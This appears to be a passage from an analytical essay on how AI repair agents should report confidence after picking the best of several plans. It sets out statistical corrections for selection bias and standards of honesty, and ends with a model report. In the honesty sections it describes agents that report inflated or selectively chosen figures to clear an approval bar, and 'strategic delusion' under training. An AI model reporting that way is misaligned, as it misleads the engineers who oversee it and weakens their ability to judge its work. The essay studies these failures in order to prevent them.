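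Test results stop being fresh evidence once the agent uses them to choose a plan. Suppose the agent tests its plan in 64 new runs and moves on to the next plan if fewer than 48 succeed. A plan that works 68.7 percent of the time will pass this 75 percent bar about one time in six. If the agent tries up to five such plans, there is about a 60 percent chance that one passes, and its score will be higher than its true success rate. The agent would then need another set of runs to evaluate that plan. A fresh evaluation also can't detect a fault in the simulator, as the refugee example showed for prediction models.

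### Splitting the evidence that already exists

If new runs would take too many resources, the agent can split its existing evidence, though this makes its choice worse. Suppose one repair works 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and the agent has 50 simulated runs of each.

| Use of the runs | Chance of choosing the worse repair | Average loss from wrong choices | Average overestimate |
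|---|---|---|---|
| All runs for both choosing and reporting | 15 percent | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Half for choosing, half for reporting | 23 percent | 2.3 points | 0 |

The figures use a normal approximation. Splitting the runs makes the reported number accurate on average, but the chosen repair works 0.8 points less often. The number is also noisier because it is based on 25 runs instead of 50. Andrews and colleagues show that ordinary splitting wastes information even for judging the plan it picks, and they derive more efficient versions.

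Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data. The agent chooses a plan using the first half and evaluates it using the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. But if the agent chooses different plans from the two halves, the average partly reflects a plan that nobody will carry out.

Iyengar and colleagues avoid splitting the data by calculating the bias from a formula and subtracting it. In their portfolio example, the corrected estimate closely followed the true results and needed only one optimisation, whereas leaving out one observation at a time would have required a separate optimisation for each. The formula needs a known cost function and a precise description of how the data lead to the decision, and a language model that weighs plans in written text has neither.

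### A second opinion from the same model

Asking the model to assess the winning plan again may not produce an independent evaluation, because if it reads the same logs with the same gaps in its knowledge, it may make the same mistakes. For example, if it mistook a faulty release for a memory leak the first time, it will probably do so again and still rate the restart highly.

In the ten-plan example, the raw estimate for the winning plan is too high by 8.7 points on average. If the errors in the second opinion are independent of those in the first, the second opinion averages 68.7 percent, which is correct. If the two share half their error variance, it averages 73.1 percent, which is too high by half as much as the raw estimate. If the errors are identical, it averages 77.4 percent, the same as the raw estimate. Agreement between the two opinions is therefore weak evidence that the plan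 is good, because shared errors also produce agreement.

Giving the reviewer new information, such as the result of a command that nobody had run, helps more than asking it to think again. The reviewer also shouldn't see the first estimate, because models tend to stick to an answer they can see. Using a different model may help, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and in Kaddour and colleagues' cross-review, both models overrated each other's patches. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs can lower its estimate without making it better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones.

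### Intervals for a plan that won

An agent that has tested its plans in simulation might report a range instead of a single number. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It contains the true value 95 percent of the time for a plan chosen before testing. If the agent instead picks the plan with the highest estimate among ten equally good ones, and the errors are independent and normal, that plan's interval contains the true value only 78 percent of the time. With fifty plans, the figure falls to 28 percent.

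Andrews and colleagues construct intervals that account for the winning plan having been chosen for its high estimate. In a small example with two plans, the winner's estimate is 77 percent and the runner-up's is 70 percent, and each has an independent normal error with a known standard deviation of 8 points.

1. If the winner's estimate had been below 70, the agent would have proposed the other plan. The agent therefore reports on this plan only when its estimate is above 70.
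2. For any supposed true chance μ, one can calculate how often the estimate would exceed 77 in the cases where it exceeds 70. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, this is Φ((μ − 77)/8) / Φ((μ − 70)/8).
3. The corrected estimate is the μ that makes this fraction one half. Here it is 73.7 percent. A plan with that true chance would get an estimate above 70 about 68 percent of the time and above 77 about 34 percent of the time.
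4. The ends of the 95 percent interval are the values of μ that make the fraction 2.5 percent and 97.5 percent, which are 42 and 92.

A 95 percent conditional interval is valid given which plan won. When the agent recommends the restart, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value in repeated use, and the same holds for every other plan. The corrected estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, although it may not be right on average.

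Conditional intervals work poorly when the top two estimates are close. If the runner-up's estimate is 76 percent, the winner's corrected estimate falls to 34 percent and its interval extends far below zero. The winner led by only a point, which the method treats as evidence that the plan may be much worse than its score.

Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. It starts from a very wide interval that is valid for both plans at once, then repeats the conditional calculation assuming the truth lies inside it. With the setting *Valuing Winners* uses, the wide interval contains the truth at least 99.5 percent of the time and extends about 24 points on either side of the estimate. The table gives the results, in percent, when the winner's estimate is 77.

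| Runner-up's estimate | Usual interval | Conditional estimate and interval | Hybrid estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 to 93 | 77 (61 to 93) | 77 (61 to 93) |
| 70 | 61 to 93 | 74 (42 to 92) | 74 (54 to 93) |
| 76 | 61 to 93 | 34 (below 0 to 87) | 54 (53 to 87) |

When the winner is far ahead, both methods leave its estimate and interval almost unchanged, as they should. When the scores are close, the hybrid does better than the other method, but its estimate of 54 percent still looks too low given that both plans scored above 75. The hybrid gets its shorter intervals by guaranteeing coverage only on average over all recommendations, not separately for each plan that might win.

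The correction can make a large difference with real data. When Andrews and colleagues applied it to an experiment on matching donations to a charity, their estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the usual confidence interval.

Unlike shrinkage, these intervals don't require a prior for the true chances, but the estimates must be right on average and have a known error size. Simulation scores can come close to meeting these requirements, at least as estimates of success in the simulator. A number that a model writes down has no standard error, and if the model overrates all its plans, the interval will also be too high.

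### Matching the correction to the purpose

No single correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes three quantities, which the ten-plan example already contains. The winning estimate is 8.7 points above the chosen plan's true chance and 5.1 points above the best plan's true chance. The remaining 3.6 points are regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best plan. In general,

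(estimate − chosen plan's value) − (estimate − best plan's value) = regret.

An engineer deciding whether to approve a repair needs to know the chosen plan's true chance of success. Someone asking how good the best available repair could be needs to know the best plan's true chance. Someone who only has to pick a repair can ignore the number and try to minimise regret.

*Valuing Winners* compares the corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. It measures the difference between the treatments in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

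- For predicting how the chosen treatment will do, cross-fitting had the least average bias when the treatments were equal or differed by up to 0.5 standard deviations.
- When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, about the difference between repairs that work 90 and 57 percent of the time, the uncorrected estimate was best for nearly every purpose.
- For minimising regret, the uncorrected estimate was always the best choice, because it uses all the data to compare the treatments.

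Bootstrap methods repeat the selection on random resamples of the data. In each resample, they compare the winner's score with the same option's score in the original data. They then subtract the average excess from the reported estimate. These methods sometimes had small overall errors, but the results depended on settings that theory doesn't determine, and some versions corrected too much.

An unbiased estimate can also be less useful than a biased one, because removing the bias usually makes the estimate noisier. If a company wants to know whether the agent's new plan beats a well-tested standard repair, the unbiased estimate may be too noisy to settle whether to switch. For such comparisons, *Valuing Winners* recommends its own intervals or the hybrid intervals when the options differ moderately. When the outcomes were simply successes and failures, as they are for repairs, the hybrid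 intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples, while the paper's own intervals stayed close to the intended 95 percent.

### Recalibrating on chosen plans

Recalibration on chosen plans is a systematic version of the discount that the engineer learns from experience. Someone collects past proposals, notes what the agent reported for each and whether the plan worked, and fits a line or curve that turns reports into success rates. In the ten-plan example, the right line is

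success rate = 30 + 0.5 × report,

which is the shrinkage formula rearranged. The fitting doesn't require anyone to know the prior or the size of the agent's errors. It also corrects baseline overconfidence. If the agent overrated every plan by 10 points, its average report would be 87.4 percent and the right line would start at 25 instead of 30, which again gives 68.7 percent.

The drawback is that this correction needs a lot of data. As with the engineer's own discount, about 200 repairs are enough to correct the average, but it takes around 1,500 to show that the slope is below 1. After 200 repairs, the slope's standard error is still about 0.5, as large as the slope itself. A developer whose agent handles one incident a day at each of 100 companies could collect 1,500 repairs in about two weeks, as long as the companies have similar faults. With less data, it is safer to correct only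 the average or combine the outcomes with a prior for the slope.

A fitted line stops being valid when the agent's way of finding and judging plans changes. Suppose the developers improve the model and cut its errors from 8 points to 4. When it chooses among ten plans, its reported confidence then averages 73.8 percent. The old line corrects this to 66.9 percent, but the chosen plans work 71.0 percent of the time. If a change to the prompt instead doubled the errors to 16 points, reported confidence would average 87.5 percent. The old line would correct this to 73.8 percent, but the chosen plans would work only 65.5 percent of the time.

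This line would stay valid if only the number of plans changed, for the same reason that explains Dawid's puzzle, but the line for the agent that faces familiar and unfamiliar faults would not. Developers may not know which case they are in, so they have reason to check the line after any change to the search.

The quality of the candidates can also change even when the search doesn't. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with the smallest model on TREC, the first round of rewrites raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points, but later rewrites lowered it by an average of 9.4. The first rewrites replaced a crude one-sentence instruction, while later ones had to improve on a better one, so Hu and Tang used a separate prior for the first round. On GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run, their acceptance rule still did significantly worse than adopting the highest-scoring candidate.

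Gaps in the record also bias recalibration. If the engineer rejects proposals that look wrong to her, whatever the agent's stated confidence, the record won't show how they would have turned out, and the fitted line will overestimate how often the agent would succeed without her.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | A sound prior and a known error size | Little computation, but many past ratings or outcomes to set the prior | Unfamiliar faults, a wrong prior, errors shared by all plans |
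| Fresh evaluation | New evidence that resembles real use and played no part in the choice | Extra runs, often hundreds for a precise answer | Flaws in the simulator, or reuse of the evidence to choose again |
| Splitting or cross-fitting | Existing evidence that divides into independent parts | Worse choices and noisier estimates | Small samples, or parts that favour different plans |
| Bias formula | A known cost function and decision rule | Mathematical work for each type of problem | Judgements that a model makes in written text |
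| Second opinion from the same model | Errors that differ from the first opinion's | One more query | The same logs and the same misunderstandings |
| Conditional interval | Estimates that are right on average, with known errors | Very wide intervals when plans are close | Near ties and baseline overconfidence |
| Hybrid interval | The same as the conditional interval | No guarantee for each plan separately | Baseline overconfidence, and small samples of successes and failures |
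| Recalibration on chosen plans | Future proposals that arise in the same way as past ones | About 200 outcomes for the average and 1,500 for the slope | A new model, prompt or search procedure, or selective approval |

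## What an honest report would have to say

An agent that has corrected its estimate can report the raw number, the corrected number or both, with or without an explanation. Which of these reports count as honest depends on the standard of honesty used.

### Three standards of honesty

Sincerity requires the agent to state the estimate it holds. Marsili explains in *Lying and Insincerity* that a speaker's sincerity depends on what they believe, not on whether the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a man who says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he believes it and is wrong, he hasn't lied. By this standard, the repair agent is honest whenever it reports the estimate it holds, however often its repairs fail.

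Accuracy on chosen plans compares the agent's reports with outcomes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a general standard of this kind in *Truthful AI*. They call an AI system honest if it states only what it believes and truthful if it states only what is true, and they prefer to enforce truthfulness, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something. For confidence reports, the equivalent standard is calibration on chosen plans, which means that the agent's stated confidence in the plans it chooses matches how often those plans succeed.

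A calibrated system can still mislead. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90 percent confidence to ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. It is perfectly calibrated, but the false statement may be the one that matters. A repair agent could be calibrated in the same way and still report 90 percent confidence that a database migration is safe when it expects that migration to destroy the data.

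The third standard is not to mislead a listener who will use the number in a known way. Even a true and sincere statement can fail this test. Suppose the repair agent tries ten plans in 100 simulated runs each and writes, "The restart worked in 77 of 100 runs." The engineer doesn't know that this was the best score of ten, so she will infer that the restart has about a 77 percent chance of working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that the ex-boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She hasn't lied on the traditional definition, but she has tried to mislead.

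Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people too, but they don't base their first standard on this because such a rule is vague and hard to enforce. The rule is less vague for confidence reports, because developers know how people will use them. An engineer or a piece of software compares the reported number with a threshold, say 75 percent, to decide whether the plan goes ahead. A report that puts the plan on the wrong side of the threshold is misleading in a way that anyone can check. At least one developer, Anthropic, already asks for more than truthfulness. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication among the kinds of deception the models should avoid.

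### The argument that a raw estimate misleads

1. The engineer takes "77 percent likely to work" to be the chance that this plan will succeed.
2. When an agent chooses a plan for its high estimate, that estimate is too high on average.
3. The agent can know this.
4. A speaker misleads a listener by making an unqualified statement that the speaker could know will give her a false belief.
5. Therefore, an agent that reports its raw estimate without qualification misleads the engineer.

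The argument doesn't assume that the agent wants to deceive anyone. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and a sincere repair agent doesn't intend that. But a speaker can mislead through carelessness, which Saul (2021) calls negligent misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a talk for a United Nations Statistical Commission panel. Her example is Fred, a public health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are declining. He knows there is a shortage of tests but doesn't consider that many listeners are unaware of it. The figure is correct, but people will misunderstand it unless they know how it was produced, and the same is true of the highest of ten estimates.

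Smith and Winkler proved the second premise for estimates that are unbiased given the true values. The premise fails if the agent drafted only one plan and would have proposed it whatever the estimate, or if the agent's estimates are correct given the whole list of plans. Whether the other premises hold depends on the engineer and on what the agent knows.

An engineer who already discounts raw estimates correctly will read 77.4 percent as 68.7, so the raw number is the right one to report to her. But this holds only if the agent has reason to think that she discounts, and the experiments on how people judge their own choices suggest that most don't. The engineer on call may also change from night to night. Evans and colleagues propose weighting each possible reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If most engineers would read 77 percent as the chance of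 success, the agent has only a weak defence in saying that it meant its raw rating.

A score of 77 misleads nobody if everyone involved treats it only as a way to rank plans. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows a model to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that the answer stays within the practice. But the words "percent likely to work" make it hard to read the score as only a ranking. An escalation threshold rules that reading out, because the software uses the score as a probability whatever the engineer thinks it means. An agent could convey only a ranking by writing "first of ten" instead of a score.

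The third premise is the most open to doubt, because the agent may have no record of past outcomes and no estimate of how large its errors are. Without these it can't calculate that the gap is 8.7 points, but it can still recognize that it chose the highest of ten noisy estimates and that this estimate is probably too high. Reporting a plain 77 percent treats the gap as zero, which the agent has good reason to doubt. It could instead write, "The true figure is probably below 77 percent, because this was the highest of ten estimates. I have no record to show how far below." Evans and colleagues point out that a confidently stated probability suggests there is little reason to look further, whereas an unconfident one encourages the listener to seek other evidence.

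Evans and colleagues' test for negligence is more lenient than this argument. It depends on what information the system had and what AI systems of the time could have recognised. Evaluators might judge this by comparing the statement with what similar systems would say in the same situation. If most repair agents would report the raw 77.4 percent, an agent that does so might pass. It would even pass with 73 percent when the best available estimate is 68.7, because Evans and colleagues wouldn't count a probability as negligent if it lies between that estimate and the one from comparison systems. The engineer would be misled either way. Evans and colleagues anticipate that all the systems in a field may share the same flaw, and suggest that evaluators could then build their own comparison system. For familiar faults with a good record of outcomes, such a system might need little more than the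 shrinkage formula.

So the argument holds for an engineer who takes the number at face value, provided the agent or its developers can tell that the plan was picked as the best of several. The argument doesn't show that the agent must know the exact correction.

### Four ways to report the same plan

Suppose again, as an illustration, that the winning raw estimate is 77.4 percent and that such plans work 68.7 percent of the time.

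An agent may not know that its plan was selected from several. One model might draft and rate the ten plans while another sees only the winner and writes the message to the engineer. The second model is sincere when it reports 77.4 percent. Evans and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other staff know is false. We might say the company has lied even though she hasn't. Evans and colleagues also say that developers who fail to give a system information it should have had may be as responsible as if the system had "knowingly" made the false statement. The blame here therefore falls mainly on the developers who dropped the other nine plans from the record.

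Checking only for sincerity could make this case more common. If training rewards both honesty and a false statement, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the statement. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. Developers who reward approved proposals and penalise insincere reports might end up with a reporting model that never learns about the comparison.

Giving the raw number is worse if the agent knows about the selection. Once it has learned that such plans work 68.7 percent of the time, 77.4 is no longer its best estimate of the chance of success, so reporting it as that chance isn't fully sincere. Marsili proposes that an uncertain speaker's statement becomes insincere when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. An agent that writes "raw rating: 77.4 percent" avoids insincerity, but it still misleads the engineer if it knows she will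 compare that number with a bar of 75. If the agent chose the raw number because that number clears the bar, it has deceived her deliberately.

It would be a weak defence of the repair agent to say that the engineer is responsible for her own inferences and could have asked how many plans the agent compared. Jonathan Adler, drawing on Kant, defends a similar view, that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief but someone who merely misleads is only partly responsible. Saul replies, according to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that a mugger is no less to blame when the victim was reckless. The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because a misled listener has to form the false belief herself, while the victim of a mugging needn't do anything. Even if the reviewer is right, the engineer would need to know about the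 other nine plans to draw the right inference, and only the agent has that information.

The agent could instead report 68.7 percent without mentioning that it has corrected the estimate. This is sincere and accurate on chosen plans, and an engineer who takes it at face value will make the right decision. But an engineer who has learned to discount the agent's reports will halve the distance from 60 percent a second time:

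60 + 0.5 × (68.7 − 60) = 64.4.

| Who makes the correction | Figure the engineer acts on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.4 percent | 8.7 points too high |
| The agent | 68.7 percent | None |
| The engineer | 68.7 percent | None |
| Both | 64.4 percent | 4.3 points too low |

Suppose an agent has already lowered its estimate to 68.7 percent, the plan's true chance of success. If a human overseer then applies a flat discount of 8.7 points, she ends up at 60 percent, which is as far below the truth as the agent's raw estimate was above it. If a failed repair loses twice as much as a successful one gains, she should approve any plan with a chance of success above 66.7 percent. She would therefore turn down a plan worth approving, because she and the agent both corrected for the same overconfidence.

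An engineer who misreads an unlabeled report of 68.7 percent hasn't been careless, because such plans work 68.7 percent of the time if the figure is corrected and 64.4 percent if it is raw. Correcting the figure without saying so is therefore acceptable when an engineer takes reports at face value, but it misleads an engineer when the agent or its developers know that she discounts them.

If the agent corrects the estimate and tells the engineer so, it meets all three standards as long as the correction is sound. But the correction depends on a prior, and calling the estimate "corrected" may give a poor guess more authority than it deserves, so the engineer also needs enough information to question the correction.

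### What the report needs to contain

An honest report has to start with the corrected estimate, because the engineer will compare it with her threshold for approval. A label next to the number has to show that it is already corrected, so that she doesn't discount it again. She also needs to know which outcome the estimate refers to, since a repair that clears the alert may not keep the service healthy.

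The raw estimate lets someone with a different prior redo the correction. Suppose the engineer thinks plans for this kind of fault work 50 percent of the time on average, rather than 60, but accepts the agent's view of how much they vary. She halves the raw estimate's distance from 50 and gets 63.7 percent. She can't do this if she sees only the agent's corrected number and doesn't know how the agent got it.

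The report should also give the number of plans compared, including variants that the agent dropped before making its list. This number doesn't affect the correction in the ten-plan example, but it does in the example with familiar and unfamiliar faults. The report should also say how many times the agent reassessed each plan, because taking the highest of several assessments is another form of selection. Ideally, the surrounding software would count both, since a model may not keep track of everything it discarded.

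The report would also have to include the second-ranked plan, because its estimate shows how close the choice was. In the ten-plan example, the second-highest raw estimate averages 71.3 percent, which corrects to 65.7. When the top two raw estimates are 77.4 and 71.3 percent, there is about a 35 percent chance that the second-ranked plan is the better one. An engineer who knows this might prefer that plan if it is faster or easier to undo.

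She also needs to know whether the final check was a fresh evaluation. If the agent writes only that it "checked the plan twice", she may take the second check as independent confirmation even if the agent only reread the same logs. If the check was fresh, the report should give the result and the number of runs so that she can tell how precise the result is.

The agent's record on chosen plans is the part of the report that a human overseer can best check for herself. It should show how many plans the agent proposed, how many of those were carried out by people, and how many of those worked, using only results from the current model and search procedure. Counts are more informative than a percentage because they also show the sample size. If 69 of 100 repairs worked, the underlying success rate could plausibly be from about 59 to 77 percent.

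### The repair agent's report

Here is an example of a full report, with figures rounded to the nearest percent. It assumes that the company requires a 75 percent chance of success.

> The proposed repair is to return the service to the previous release. Its estimated chance of success is 69 percent after correction for selection, which is below the 75 percent bar for approval. Success means that the alert clears and the service stays healthy for 24 hours. The raw estimate, made before the choice, was 77 percent. The correction halves the distance from 60 percent, the average success rate of candidate plans for faults like this one. The agent compared 10 plans, having dropped no others earlier, and assessed each one once before choosing. The closest rival was restarting the service, with a raw estimate of 71 percent and a corrected estimate of 66 percent. As a final check, the agent reread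 the same logs, which was not a fresh evaluation and did not change the estimate. This version of the agent has proposed 100 repairs, with an average raw estimate of 77 percent. Engineers carried out all 100, and 69 worked.

The original message, "77 percent likely to work", would have met the threshold, but this one doesn't, even though the plan and the agent's raw estimate are the same.

### Will the engineer read it?

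An engineer dealing with an outage in the middle of the night may read only the first two lines of a report. Evans and colleagues similarly worry that if AI systems attach caveats to every statement, people could come to ignore the caveats as they ignore companies' terms of service. They expect users to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly, partly because an occasional caveat better shows which statements are unusually uncertain.

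This is a good objection to reporting the raw number with a warning under it. An engineer who skips the warning will overestimate the plan by 8.7 points, and one who reads it still has to work out how much to subtract. The objection is weaker against the report above, because someone who reads only the first two lines has the corrected number and knows not to discount it again.

The details are mostly for other readers, or for the engineer, who may want them only when something looks odd and can ask for them then. A developer could use the number of plans to notice that a larger planning budget has changed the reports, and an auditor could compare the raw estimates with the log. Evans and colleagues suggest that users question an AI system about its own statements, for example by asking whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind, or whether a trusted third party would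 call the statement misleading. The engineer could ask whether the estimate would be the same if this had been the agent's only plan. Such questions help only if the agent can answer them truthfully, which it can't do if the model writing the report was never given the other nine plans.

Some readers will see the number without the rest of the report. In another of Saul's examples, Fred explains that the test shortage accounts for the decline in confirmed COVID-19 rates, but someone edits out the explanation and the interview goes viral. Similarly, a company dashboard might copy "69 percent" but drop the words "already corrected for selection", and a manager might then lower it a second time. Developers could make this less likely by storing the raw and corrected estimates in separate, clearly named fields, so that the label stays with the number.

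Putting the number near the top may bias how the engineer reads the logs, as the experiment by Boyle, Russo and Kim suggests. When there is time, the software could ask for her own estimate before showing the agent's. During an outage there may not be time, and it is probably better to show her a correct number first, because she might never reach it in a fuller report.
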